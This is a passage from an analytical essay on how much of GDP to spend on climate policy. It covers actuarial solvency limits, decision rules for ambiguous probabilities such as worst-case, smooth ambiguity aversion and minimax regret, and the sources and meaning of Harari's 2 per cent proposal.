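Actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, also worry about ruin, but they accept a small chance of it. Trust, Saye and colleagues (2025), in *Planetary Solvency*, explain that European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a once-in-200-years loss, which leaves them a 0.5 per cent chance of failing in any one year. Designers of nuclear plants must allow for hazards that occur once in 10,000 years. Trust and colleagues want governments to treat the planet in a similar way and keep the probability of very bad outcomes to "an acceptably small value".

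As a budget rule, this means choosing a tolerable probability of ruin and then spending the least that keeps the probability below it. The rule fits Article 3.3 well, because the article calls for cost-effective measures but leaves their goal open, and the limit supplies that goal. The rule also avoids several of the hardest numbers in the economic estimates, since it doesn't use η or δ or require knowing exactly how bad the outcome beyond the limit would be.

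Weitzman's probabilities and Stern's costs illustrate how a solvency limit would work. Stern estimated that holding greenhouse gases to 550 parts per million would cost 1 per cent of GDP, and later estimated 2 per cent for about 500 parts per million. The table shows the cost of keeping the chance of eventual warming of 6 °C or more below three different limits.

| Tolerable chance of 6 °C or more | Thin tail | Intermediate tail | Fat tail |
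|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% of GDP or less | 1% of GDP or less | Between 1 and 2% of GDP |
| 1% | 1% of GDP | 2% of GDP | More than 2% of GDP |
| 0.5% | Between 1 and 2% of GDP | More than 2% of GDP | More than 2% of GDP |

The probability estimates matter as much as the limit, so a government also needs a rule for choosing between conflicting estimates. The costs are also out of date, because holding concentrations to 500 parts per million would now mean bringing them down. *Parasol Lost* (Trust, Bettis and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of 534 parts per million at the end of 2023, rising by about 4 a year.

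#### Yearly limits and lifetime limits

Trust and colleagues contrast the insurers' 0.5 per cent with the carbon budgets that governments use, which set how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit. These budgets typically leave a 50 per cent chance of exceeding a temperature limit. The two figures are not directly comparable, because missing a temperature target is not the same as insolvency, and the insurers' figure is for a single year while the 50 per cent covers the whole period. Spread evenly over the 75 years to 2100, a 50 per cent chance is about 0.9 per cent a year, which is less than twice the insurers' limit rather than a hundred times it.

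The insurers' standard is too loose for climate catastrophe. It allows a 0.5 per cent chance of failure each year, which adds up to 39 per cent over a century. Society can accept this for a single insurer because other firms and the state can deal with the failure, but nobody would be left to rescue the world. The nuclear standard implies about 1 per cent over a century, which is a more sensible starting point.

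A limit for climate alone is not enough either. If society allowed each of Martin and Pindyck's seven catastrophes a 0.5 per cent chance per year, at least one would strike in 3.4 per cent of years, and the chance of escaping all of them for a century would be 3 per cent. An overall limit would be better, because society could then reduce whichever risks are cheapest to reduce.

#### The Planetary Solvency reports

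The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body, published *Planetary Solvency* with the University of Exeter in January 2025. The report calls a planet solvent if it can keep supplying the food, water and stable climate that society depends on, much as a solvent pension scheme can keep paying pensions. It proposes a "risk appetite", a statement of which risks society is willing to run, and a grid that rates each danger by likelihood and severity.

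| Rating | Loss of GDP | Deaths | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 50% or more | Over 4 billion | 3 °C or more by 2050 |
| Catastrophic | 25% or more | Over 2 billion | 2 °C or more by 2050 |
| Decimation | 10% or more | Over 800 million | Limited to 2 °C by 2050 |
| Severe | 5% or more | Over 400 million | Limited to 1.5 °C by 2050 after an overshoot |

The grid's lowest band of likelihood is anything under 1 per cent, so a danger with a chance of one in 200, the standard that inspired the grid, falls in the same box as one with a chance of one in 10,000. The labels shared by warming, deaths and losses are also easy to misread. *Parasol Lost* calls "catastrophic" warming before 2050 likely, a reasonable projection given that the planet is about 1.4 °C warmer than before industrialization and is warming by 0.27 °C a decade. That does not mean the deaths or losses in the same row are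 likely. Trust and colleagues caution in the 2025 report that a catastrophic level of warming need not bring an immediate catastrophic economic shock.

The economic figures need similar care. The 2025 report quotes a warning to "expect 50% GDP destruction" between 2070 and 2090, which the University of Exeter's *Risk-informed policies needed to avoid climate meltdown* presents as the team's prediction. The figure comes from a reverse stress test, in which an insurer imagines its own failure and works back to what could cause it. For climate, the analysts assume GDP falls to zero at some temperature, such as 4 or 5 °C, and draw a curve from today's small losses to that point. The method is good for finding weak spots, but the size of the loss is an assumption. Global Tipping Points' *Planetary Solvency Dashboard*, an online version of the ratings, also gives a 19 per cent loss of GDP by 2050,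 which matches the original estimate in the Potsdam study. According to PIK, the researchers revised that study after criticism, then retracted it because the journal considered the changes too large for a correction.

Trust and colleagues suggest starting from the highest available estimate of economic loss and lowering it only when evidence shows it is too high. For 3 °C of warming by 2100, the estimates they cite run from 2 to 63 per cent of GDP, so this policy would start at 63. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that treating evidence so unequally will distort people's beliefs over time. The usual reply is that regulators aim to prevent harm rather than discover the truth. That is a fair reason to give alarming studies some extra weight, but under this rule one mistaken study could set every government's budget until someone refuted it.

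*Parasol Lost*, published in January 2026, uses satellite data, ancient climates and recent warming to argue that climate sensitivity may be near the top of the IPCC's range. If so, any given concentration of greenhouse gases is more likely to lead to ruin, and staying below a given limit costs more. The paper calls for a recovery plan like those regulators require of banks, with rapid cuts in methane, an end to deforestation, a faster energy transition and research into "emergency brakes" that would cool the planet directly.

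Neither report sets a tolerable probability of ruin or calculates the lowest cost of staying within one. They list events that should be "well outside risk appetite", among them warming above 1.5 °C, which is now close to unavoidable. No amount of spending can satisfy a limit that the world is about to cross, so the rule can't determine what share of GDP to spend unless someone sets a limit that is still within reach. Estimates of the cost of meeting the Paris limits come closer to a budget.

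### Objections

#### Does precaution forbid everything?

The best-known objection to precautionary principles is that every choice carries risks, including the choice to do nothing. Sunstein writes that consistent precaution would be paralysing, "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all". Expensive energy keeps people poor, and poverty causes deaths. Nuclear plants can have accidents. Spraying particles into the air to cool the planet could disrupt rainfall, and if the spraying stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return within years. A rule against any activity that might cause serious harm would prohibit both burning coal and most ways of replacing it.

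Critics combine this with the complaint about Article 3.3 into what Steel calls the dilemma objection, that weak versions of the principle are true but trivial and strong ones contradict themselves. Requiring a minimum of evidence before the principle applies doesn't help, because the side effects of a precaution may meet it too. Some defenders reply that a precaution is always against one particular danger, as when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics against infection. Steel rejects this reply because it gives no reason to ignore the other harms, such as resistant bacteria.

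His consistency test is a better answer because it judges the danger and the remedy by the same standard. It permits a moderate carbon tax but would probably block large-scale spraying until someone could show how to keep the spraying from stopping suddenly. The test can also leave society with no permitted option if every remedy carries a plausible threat as large as the danger. Climate policy doesn't face that problem, because many ways of cutting emissions carry only modest risks.

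In a formal version of the charge, the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle conflicts with other reasonable requirements on choice, including an "Archimedean" condition under which a large enough change in one risk can always make up for a change in another. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* replies that this condition fails if some harms are too bad for any gain to offset, and that Peterson's definition of the principle is inadequate. The reply defends the principle's coherence only for people who accept that such harms exist.

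#### Which disasters count?

If the mere possibility of a disaster is enough to justify a precaution, someone can always imagine a disaster that the precaution itself might cause. Hopster notes that supporters and critics of the precautionary principle agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility and not a "far-fetched fantasy". They disagree about how to tell the two apart. The philosopher David Resnik would ask whether scientists have reasons to take a hypothesis seriously, for instance because it fits what they already know or resembles past events. He distinguishes plausibility from probability, so a threat can be plausible even if it is extremely unlikely.

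Warming of 6 °C easily passes this test, because physicists understand the feedbacks that could produce it and Weitzman's estimates put its chance well above any usual cut-off. The test is less helpful for human extinction through climate change, where a chain of plausible steps leads to an outcome that nobody can assess. Plausibility also doesn't determine how much a government should spend. One plausible threat may be a thousand times as likely as another, and a rule that spends the same on both will waste money or lives. Letting minute probabilities dominate the decision is the opposite mistake, and it repeats the problem with Pascal's wager.

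#### The number comes back

A solvency limit depends on both the tolerable probability of catastrophe and the actual one, although precaution was supposed to work without reliable odds. At 500 parts per million, Weitzman puts the chance of 6 °C of warming at 0.2 per cent with a thin-tailed distribution and 4 per cent with a fat-tailed one. A government can't know whether it has met a 1 per cent limit without deciding which distribution is right.

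A government that sets a tolerable probability is also implicitly judging how bad the catastrophe would be, even if it never calculates this. Suppose the tail is thin and the government lowers its limit from 1 to 0.2 per cent. On Stern's figures this costs another 1 per cent of GDP, or about 1.4 per cent of consumption. With η = 2, the extra spending is worthwhile only if 6 °C would destroy at least 64 per cent of consumption. If the tail is fat, the same spending lowers the chance of 6 °C from 6 to 4 per cent, and a loss of 42 per cent is enough to justify it.

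Defenders of solvency limits can reply that citizens find it easier to discuss an acceptable chance of disaster than the value of η. Insurance regulators have agreed on one in 200 without settling any philosophical dispute. Trust and colleagues concede that such limits are value judgements and want governments to be open about who makes them. These are good reasons to use limits in public debate, but only if someone also reports what the limit costs. Under a one-in-200 limit, a 0.49 per cent chance is acceptable and a 0.51 per cent chance is intolerable, whatever it costs to reduce the risk from one to the other. If that reduction costs 5 per cent of GDP, a sensible government will reconsider the limit, which requires comparing the cost with the benefit.

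## When experts disagree about the odds: worst-case, ambiguity and regret rules

A limit on the probability of ruin is hard to apply when scientists give different probabilities. In the 2007 survey on the Atlantic circulation, experts put the chance of a collapse at 4 °C of warming anywhere from zero to 40 per cent or more. Heal and Millner (2015), in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, call climate change an "out-of-sample" problem. Little warming has happened so far, so past data can't show which models will be right about a much hotter planet. A government may then have several estimates and no grounds for rejecting any of them, and the share of GDP it should spend depends on how it combines them.

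### Four rules and three models

Suppose three models put the chance of losing half of consumption at 1, 5 and 15 per cent, a single payment would remove the danger, and η is 2. A government that trusted only one model would pay up to 1.0, 4.8 or 13.0 per cent of consumption, depending on the model.

The simplest rule is to average the estimates, which is what a government maximising expected utility would do if it trusted the models equally. The average is 7 per cent, which justifies paying up to 6.5 per cent of consumption.

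Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a more cautious rule in 1989. The government calculates each option's expected utility under every model and judges the option by the lowest value. Paying gives the same expected utility under all three models, and not paying is worst under the 15 per cent model, so the government would pay up to 13.0 per cent. Maximin without probabilities would justify any payment below 50 per cent.

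Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published a rule in 2005 that lies between averaging and the worst case. The government again works out expected utility under each model, but gives extra weight to the low results before it averages them. The size of this extra weight reflects its ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, which economists measure with a number ξ (xi). In the example, the largest payment w satisfies

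1/(1−w) = [average of (1+p)^(1+ξ)]^(1/(1+ξ))

where p is each model's probability of catastrophe. With ξ = 0 this is plain averaging, and as ξ grows the answer approaches the worst-case rule. With ξ = 10, the three terms are 1.12, 1.71 and 4.65. Their average is 2.49, whose eleventh root is 1.087, so w is 8.0 per cent. The government acts as if it believed in a single probability of 8.7 per cent instead of 7.

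Minimax regret uses no weights. Regret is the gap between what a choice delivers and what the best choice would have delivered under the model that turns out to be right. Suppose it costs 7.0 per cent of consumption to remove the danger. If the government pays and the 1 per cent model is right, it has paid 6.0 points more than the protection was worth. If it refuses and the 15 per cent model is right, it has passed up protection worth 6.0 points more than the price. The two regrets are equal at 7.0 per cent, so the government would pay any lower price and refuse any higher one. Measuring regret in utility instead of consumption raises this threshold to 7.4 per cent.

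| Rule | Largest payment, as a share of consumption |
|---|---|
| Average the estimates | 6.5% |
| Minimax regret | 7.0% |
| Extra weight on bad estimates, ξ = 10 | 8.0% |
| Extra weight on bad estimates, ξ = 50 | 11.2% |
| Worst case | 13.0% |

The rules also differ when a government can buy part of a programme. Suppose the full programme costs 5 per cent of consumption, and half of it costs half as much and halves the probability of catastrophe in every model. A government that averages the estimates buys the whole programme, and so does one that uses the worst estimate. A government that follows minimax regret buys about 70 per cent of it, for 3.5 per cent of consumption, because a partial programme limits both the loss from spending too much if the risk is low and the loss from spending too little if it is high.

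### Is it reasonable to dislike unknown odds?

The case for ambiguity aversion goes back to a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single belief about the second urn can justify this, because red and black can't both have a chance below one half. These preferences therefore violate Leonard Savage's axioms, the standard foundation of expected utility.

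Millner, Dietz and Heal argue in *Ambiguity and climate policy* that these axioms are the wrong standard when information is incomplete or contradictory. They point out that people often stick to their choice in Ellsberg's experiment even after someone explains how it violates the axioms, whereas they often correct themselves in other well-known puzzles about risk. Savage himself wanted to confine his theory to "small worlds", in which a person can foresee every possibility.

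People can stick to a mistake, so this evidence is suggestive at best. A defender of averaging can also object that a government with ξ = 10 pays up to 1.5 per cent of consumption more than its own average of the odds would justify, and that this money could reduce some other danger. Ambiguity aversion is easier to defend as a value a society may hold than as something reason requires.

It doesn't always raise the payment either. The policies in the next table all lower the average estimate from 7 to 6 per cent, but they differ in which model's estimate they reduce. The figures are the largest payments, as shares of consumption.

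| Estimates after the policy (1%, 5% and 15% before) | Average | ξ = 10 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 4% and 14% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 1%, 5% and 12% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| 0%, 3% and 15% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0 |

An ambiguity-averse government spends more on a policy that works under the most pessimistic model, and less on one that works only if the danger was already small. Millner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The effect on climate budgets therefore depends on whether emissions cuts help most under the pessimistic models or the optimistic ones.

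### Twenty estimates of climate sensitivity

Millner and colleagues applied the 2005 rule to climate sensitivity, giving equal weight to 20 conflicting published probability distributions. They ran Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy for sensitivities from 1 to 10 °C, with and without programmes to cut emissions, setting η at 2 and time preference at 0.1 per cent a year. Their typical ambiguity-averse decision maker has ξ = 10, a value based partly on experiments in which people gave up about 10 per cent of a lottery's expected value to avoid unknown odds.

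They report that limiting carbon dioxide to 560 parts per million yields a net gain of 0.63 per cent of consumption without ambiguity aversion and 0.76 per cent with ξ = 50. A stricter limit of 420 parts per million yields 0.09 per cent without ambiguity aversion and 0.25 per cent with ξ = 50. Even extreme ambiguity aversion therefore adds less than 0.2 percentage points.

The effect is small because of the damage function. Nordhaus's function reduces GDP by 6.5 per cent at 5 °C, so the 20 distributions imply nearly the same economic future even though they imply different temperatures. When Millner and colleagues switched to Weitzman's function, which reduces GDP by 25 per cent at 5 °C, the gain from the 560 programme rose to tens of per cent of consumption, and ambiguity aversion had a large effect on that gain. In the published version, *Scientific ambiguity and climate policy*, Millner,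 Dietz and Heal (2013) conclude that with Weitzman's function ambiguity aversion affects welfare about as much as better-known parameters do.

### Eleven experts on the Atlantic circulation

Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni (2017), in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks Under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, treated the answers of eleven experts in the 2007 Atlantic survey as eleven equally weighted models, each of which gives the chance of a collapse as a function of warming by 2100. They assumed that a collapse would cost 20 per cent of GDP every year after 2100. That is the average size of past disasters that cost at least 10 per cent, and they call its use here speculative.

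The experts disagree less about the chance of a collapse at low warming than at high warming. At 6 °C, two put it at 90 per cent and others at zero, but nearly all of them think a collapse unlikely if warming stays small. Cutting emissions therefore reduces the disagreement as well as the risk, which makes ambiguity aversion a reason to cut more. Berger and colleagues find that this pattern in the estimates matters much more than the exact form of the decision maker's preferences.

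They put the catastrophe into a version of Nordhaus's model that keeps risk aversion separate from attitudes to growth and time. The table shows the model's optimal emissions.

| Assumptions | Emissions, 2010–2100 (billion tonnes of CO2) | Social cost of carbon in 2015, per tonne | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 3,813 | $17.7 | 3.1 °C |
| Catastrophe, risk aversion 1, estimates averaged | 3,230 | $20.8 | 2.9 °C |
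| Catastrophe, risk aversion 1, ambiguity-averse | 3,096 | $21.5 | 2.8 °C |
| Catastrophe, risk aversion 10, estimates averaged | 2,195 | $27.0 | 2.5 °C |

The possibility of a catastrophe and high risk aversion account for most of the change in the social cost of carbon, and ambiguity aversion adds only 70 cents a tonne. At 40 billion tonnes a year, those 70 cents raise the value of stopping one year's emissions by about $28 billion, or 0.03 per cent of world GDP. Across the whole table, that value rises from about 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of GDP.

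The assumed loss from a collapse matters more. With risk aversion at 4, Berger and colleagues raised the aversion to disagreement between experts from 0 to 10, which cut recommended emissions by 8 per cent. The cut was about 1 per cent when they assumed a collapse costs 10 per cent of GDP, and 20 per cent when they assumed a cost of 30 per cent.

### Regret across climate models and discount rates

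Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, reject averaging altogether. They see no good basis for equal weights, because the set of available climate models depends on which research teams choose to take part, and some models share computer code. They also doubt that anyone can rank the models reliably, since a model that reproduces the past well may still be wrong about the future.

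They took six climate models that predict between 1.6 and 2.4 °C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon emitted. They calculated the emissions path with the lowest combined cost of climate damage and emissions cuts for each model, using a 5 per cent discount rate. They then worked out how much more each path would cost if one of the other five models were right.

The minimax regret rule selects the path designed for the model from China's First Institute of Oceanography, which has the third-lowest warming. By the paper's definition, this path's greatest regret is 0.0207, which at the paper's discount rate equals a loss of about 0.1 per cent of GDP every year. The paper reports 0.0175, which is the greatest regret of any path if the Chinese model is right, but the choice of path is the same. The worst-case rule would select the path for the hottest model, whose greatest regret is about 0.25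 per cent of GDP a year. These losses are small because the calculation assumes that damage rises smoothly with temperature and includes no catastrophe.

DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, also accounted for disagreement over the discount rate. They combined the six climate models with seven discount rates from 1 to 7 per cent, then compared the best policy for each of the 42 combinations, along with doing nothing. The minimax-regret policy used a discount rate of 2 per cent and kept warming below 2 °C for most of the cost and damage figures they tried.

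Much of this result is arithmetic. As in the dispute over the Stern Review, lasting losses count for far more at low discount rates, so a rule that guards against the largest regret tends to favour low rates. Regretting a discount rate is also somewhat odd, because future measurements may show which climate model was right but not how much future people ought to count. DeCanio and colleagues nevertheless consider the method an attractive way for a government to handle moral disagreement.

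The choice of rule can matter a great deal in other models. *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report* (2015) ranks limits on total carbon emissions under several decision rules, using the IPCC's ranges for costs, warming and damage. In its results, attitudes to uncertainty are as important as time discounting.

### Plans that do tolerably well in many futures

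Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for problems where people can't agree on probabilities. Analysts simulate a few candidate plans under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which a plan fails, revise the plan to cope with them, and run the simulations again. They want a plan that does tolerably well across a wide range of futures and leaves room to change course, even if another plan would be better in the most likely future.

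*Computational Intelligence for Studying Sustainability Challenges* applies methods of this kind to climate policy. It compares nine policy regimes across 600 cases that differ in climate sensitivity, the amount of carbon natural sinks can absorb, the discount rate, and how easily clean energy can replace fossil fuels. It tests whether each regime stabilises emissions and keeps warming within 2 °C at the end of the century. The best policy varies markedly from case to case, and it has to be stronger if climate sensitivity is high or clean energy is a poor substitute for fossil fuels.

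In the three-model example, running the risk is as good as having 99.0, 95.2 or 87.0 per cent of normal consumption for certain, depending on the model. If a society will tolerate nothing below 90 under any model, doing nothing fails and any payment up to 10 per cent passes. If it will tolerate 85, doing nothing passes too. The method needs no probabilities for the models, but someone has to decide what is tolerable, and it gives a range of acceptable budgets instead of a single share. A range may be more honest, because a single best policy is hard to define. *A Satisficing Framework for Environmental Policy Under Model Uncertainty* attributes this difficulty to economists' disagreement about the ethical aims of climate policy as well as about the climate.

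### Objections

#### The list of models decides the answer

Every rule needs a list of admissible models, and small changes to the list can alter the payment more than the choice of rule does. The table shows the largest payments in the example, as shares of consumption, for five lists.

| Estimates on the list | Average | Minimax regret | ξ = 10 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 15% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 13.0% |
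| 1%, 5% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% | 5.0% | 6.5% | 6.6% | 13.0% |
| 1%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 15% | 5.8% | 7.0% | 6.8% | 13.0% |
| 1%, 5%, 15%, 30% | 11.3% | 12.0% | 15.5% | 23.1% |

Adding two more studies that estimate 5 per cent lowers the average but leaves the worst case and minimax regret unchanged, because those two rules depend only on the extreme estimates. This is sensible if the new studies copy the old one, but it ignores useful evidence if they are independent. Under either rule, a single alarming study can nearly double the payment.

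Recent American politics shows how contentious such a list could be. Manski's *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a July 2025 report for the US Department of Energy in which five scientists, known for dissenting from mainstream climate science, argued that warming might do less economic damage than most people believe. In September the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that the evidence of harm had grown stronger, but did not discuss the content of the July report. Manski criticises both sides for claiming too much certainty, and recommends minimax regret because it needs no probabilities and is less extreme than maximin.

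The usual reply to this objection is that averaging also needs a list of models, and weights for them. Berger and colleagues also require every model on the list to be consistent with the available evidence, so a government can't add an estimate just because someone has proposed it. That helps, but evidence about a much hotter planet is too sparse to exclude many models. Manski and colleagues accept that no finite list covers dangers nobody has thought of. *Decision-making under model misspecification* assumes that all models are wrong to some degree and looks for ways to allow for this in climate policy.

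Another difficulty with the 2005 rule is that it needs a probability for each model, which Millner and colleagues admit leaves them uneasy. If nobody can say how likely the models are to be right, a government would need a second rule for its uncertainty about those probabilities, then a third, and so on.

#### A government may abandon its own plan

Ambiguity-averse choices can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose a country knows it has a one-in-three chance of a disastrous drought. The remaining two-thirds probability is split between disastrous floods and mild weather, in proportions nobody knows. In 2050 the country will learn whether the weather will be mild, and if not, it can defend itself against drought or floods but not both.

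Under the worst-case rule, the country should plan today to defend against floods. That leaves a known one-in-three chance of disaster, whereas defending against drought leaves a chance that could be as high as two-thirds. If the country learns in 2050 that the weather won't be mild, the chance of drought is somewhere between one-third and certainty, and the chance of floods between zero and two-thirds. Under the same rule it should now defend against drought, so it abandons its plan even though it had already allowed for this news. A government that held a single set of probabilities and updated them in the ordinary way would never switch plans like this.

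Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji answered in 2009 with a version of their rule that works backwards. The government first decides what it would do in 2050 and then values today's options on that basis, so it never makes a plan that it will later drop. However, it may settle on a plan that looks worse today. With the worst-case rule, the country would plan to defend against drought from the start.

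Millner and colleagues tested how much inconsistency matters for climate. Their consistent version assumed that scientists never learn more about climate sensitivity, and their inconsistent one assumed that all disagreement ends after thirty years. With Nordhaus's damage function, the results were almost indistinguishable. With the steeper function they differed, and the version that gave the larger gain changed at an η of about 2. Inconsistency is therefore a more serious problem for catastrophes than where the stakes are low.

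#### An option that nobody chooses can change the ranking

Minimax regret has a defect that averaging and the worst-case rule do not have. Suppose removing the danger costs 6 per cent of consumption, and the government can also expand coal, which raises consumption by 5 per cent but triples the probability of catastrophe in each model. For each option, the first three columns give the guaranteed level of consumption that would be equally good, as a percentage of normal consumption.

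| Option | 1% model | 5% model | 15% model | Greatest regret without the coal option | Greatest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 99.0 | 95.2 | 87.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Pay 6% | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Expand coal | 101.9 | 91.3 | 72.4 | | 21.6 |

Under the regret rule, the government pays for protection if coal is not an option. If coal is added, the government does nothing instead, even though it rejects coal, which has by far the greatest regret. Coal would have been the best choice under the 1 per cent model, so adding it increases the regret of paying for protection if that model is right.

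Defenders can reply that regret is about missed opportunities, so it should depend on what the government could have done. This is fair if expanding coal was a serious possibility. But then anyone who can add an option to the list can influence the budget, even if they don't want that option. The climate studies avoid the problem only by fixing the list in advance. Manski and colleagues compared six emissions paths, each the best under one model, and acknowledge that a path outside this list might have a lower maximum regret.

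## The two per cent of GDP proposal

In January 2022 the historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Sapiens*, wrote in *Time* magazine that humanity could prevent catastrophic climate change by investing an extra 2 per cent of world GDP a year in clean technology and infrastructure, compared with 2020. World GDP was about $85 trillion, so this meant spending $1.7 trillion more a year. A single spending target is much simpler for a government than comparing policies under several models and decision rules. Harari called the figure a "rough guesstimate" and repeated it that June in a TED talk, *The Actual Cost of Preventing Climate Breakdown* (2022).

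Harari got the 2 per cent figure by starting from a limit of 1.5 °C of warming and looking up what it would cost to keep to it. He did not base the figure on the odds of a catastrophe or the size of the loss.

### A limit first, then a price

Two economists at Berkeley, Fisher and Le (2014), had already defended this way of reasoning in *Reflections on Climate Policy*. They argue that economists can't use models to put a value on the worst effects of warming, such as a sea ten metres higher, so society should adopt the limit that climate scientists recommend. They compare the cost of meeting that limit to an insurance premium and estimate it at 1 to 2 per cent of world GDP. They see little use in estimating willingness to pay, because if society would pay 10 per cent to avoid a catastrophe and avoiding it costs 1 or 2, the 10 per cent makes no difference to the decision. Engineers also know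 far more about the cost of wind farms than anyone knows about a catastrophe that has never happened.

This works well as long as the price is low. If meeting the limit cost 20 per cent of GDP, someone would have to ask whether it was worth that much, which is the valuation Fisher and Le wanted to avoid. The price also depends on the limit and the year. Fisher and Le list the IPCC's median estimates from 2014 as shares of GDP, but the IPCC gave them as percentages of consumption lost.

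| Greenhouse gases in 2100 (parts per million, CO2 equivalent) | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430–480 | 1.7% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| 480–530 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| 530–580 | 0.6% | 1.7% | 3.8% |

Fisher and Le's 1 to 2 per cent fits the loosest of these limits, and only until about 2050. They also measure their 2 °C from the end of the twentieth century, so it equals about 2.8 °C above preindustrial temperatures. The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits countries to stay well below 2 °C above preindustrial temperatures and to try for 1.5 °C. Their premium would therefore have limited warming much less than Paris requires.

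### Where Harari found his figure

Two of Harari's three sources were reports from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy markets, and the IPCC. In the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2022*, total energy investment rises from just over 2 per cent of world GDP in 2017–2021 to nearly 4 per cent by 2030 on a path to net zero emissions in 2050, an increase of almost 2 points. From the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C, Harari took the figure that clean energy investment needs to be about 3 per cent of GDP. He subtracted the 1 per cent that the world was already spending, leaving about 2 per cent.

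Both calculations give 2 percentage points of GDP, but they cover different kinds of investment. The IEA's increase covers all energy investment, and spending on fossil fuels falls on its path to net zero, so clean investment has to rise by more than 2 points. The 2 points obtained by subtraction from the IPCC's figure cover only clean energy.

His third source is a Reuters poll of climate economists, in which most respondents said that net zero by 2050 would take annual investment of 2 to 3 per cent of world output. *Climate inaction costlier than net zero transition* (Nair, 2021) also reports a median estimate of $44 trillion for the total. These answers are inconsistent. If the world economy grows by 3 per cent a year, 2 to 3 per cent of output until 2050 adds up to between $77 trillion and $115 trillion, while $44 trillion is only about 1.1 per cent of output over the same period. The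 highest estimate in the poll was almost $140 trillion. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) cited estimates of 0.6 to 1 per cent of GDP in extra investment over two decades.

Harari's 2 per cent is a fair reading of this evidence, but 1 or 4 per cent would have been defensible too. The figure also leaves out farming and land use, where he expects people to cut emissions cheaply by eating less meat.

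### Four things called a cost

Suppose a family needs a new car and buys an electric one for $35,000 instead of a petrol one for $30,000. The total investment is $35,000 and the extra investment is $5,000. If the electric car saves $600 a year in fuel and repairs for twelve years, the family gets back $7,200, so the net cost is minus $2,200. If the family borrows at 10 per cent, those savings are worth only about $4,100 today, and the net cost is about $900. A single purchase cannot show lost GDP, which is the change in what the whole economy produces once battery factories have hired workers and refineries have laid them off.

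People call all four "the cost" of climate policy. I4CE, a French climate research institute, warns in *From trillions back to millions* (2025) that estimates of the climate finance the world needs differ by orders of magnitude depending on whether they count total or extra costs, and that some reports mix the two.

Harari's 2 per cent is extra investment. It would reduce GDP by 2 per cent only if it produced nothing and took all its workers and materials from other production, and some analysts think that GDP would rise. The IEA's *Net Zero by 2050* (2021) includes a joint analysis with the IMF in which the investment boom makes world GDP 4 per cent higher in 2030 than it would be on current trends. But in 2021 the world was emerging from the Covid-19 recession, and new projects could employ people who were out of work. Building a solar farm also adds to GDP, so GDP can rise while households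 consume less.

Economic models differ even on whether stricter climate action helps or harms the economy before 2050. *Economic implications of climate overshoot* (Dodds, Calzadilla and colleagues, 2024) uses two models to compare a path that never exceeds 1.5 °C of warming with paths that reach 1.6 to 1.9 °C and return to 1.5 °C by 2100. In one model, the stricter path raised economic growth until 2050 because early investment made the whole economy use energy and materials more efficiently. In the other, which held demand for energy services fixed and counted efficiency gains only within the energy system, the stricter path cost more until 2050.

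Dodds and colleagues then added climate damage, cleaner air and better diets to the comparison. Exceeding 1.5 °C was cheaper overall only if damage was very low, the health benefits were zero and the discount rate was at least 3 per cent. This is good evidence for acting early. It does not show whether 1.5 °C is the right limit, because both paths end at the same temperature.

### What the Paris limits cost and what the world spends

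The next table sets out the main estimates. Murray's *How investing 1.3 per cent of GDP could decarbonise the global economy* reports a figure from the Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of companies and experts. Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tracked climate investment for the Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, in *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*. Cambridge Judge Business School published a summary of *Too hot to think straight, too cold to panic*, a March 2025 report by Boston Consulting Group and Cambridge researchers.

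| Estimate | What it measures | Aim | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2022 | Total energy investment, including fossil fuels | Net zero by 2050 | Nearly 4% of GDP in 2030 |
| Abraham and colleagues | Total climate investment | The least demanding of several scenarios | $6.2 trillion a year by 2035, about 4% of GDP |
| Harari in *Time* | Extra investment | 1.5 °C | 2% of GDP a year |
| IMF, in Nair | Extra investment | Net zero by 2050 | 0.6–1% of GDP a year |
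| Energy Transitions Commission, in Murray | Investment to decarbonise the economy | Net zero | 1.3% of GDP |
| Cambridge Judge Business School | Investment in cutting emissions and in adaptation | 2 °C | 1–2% of all GDP until 2100 |
| IPCC, 2022 | Lost GDP | 2 °C | 1.3–2.7% of GDP in 2050 |
| IPCC, 2022 | Lost GDP | 1.5 °C | 2.6–4.2% of GDP in 2050 |

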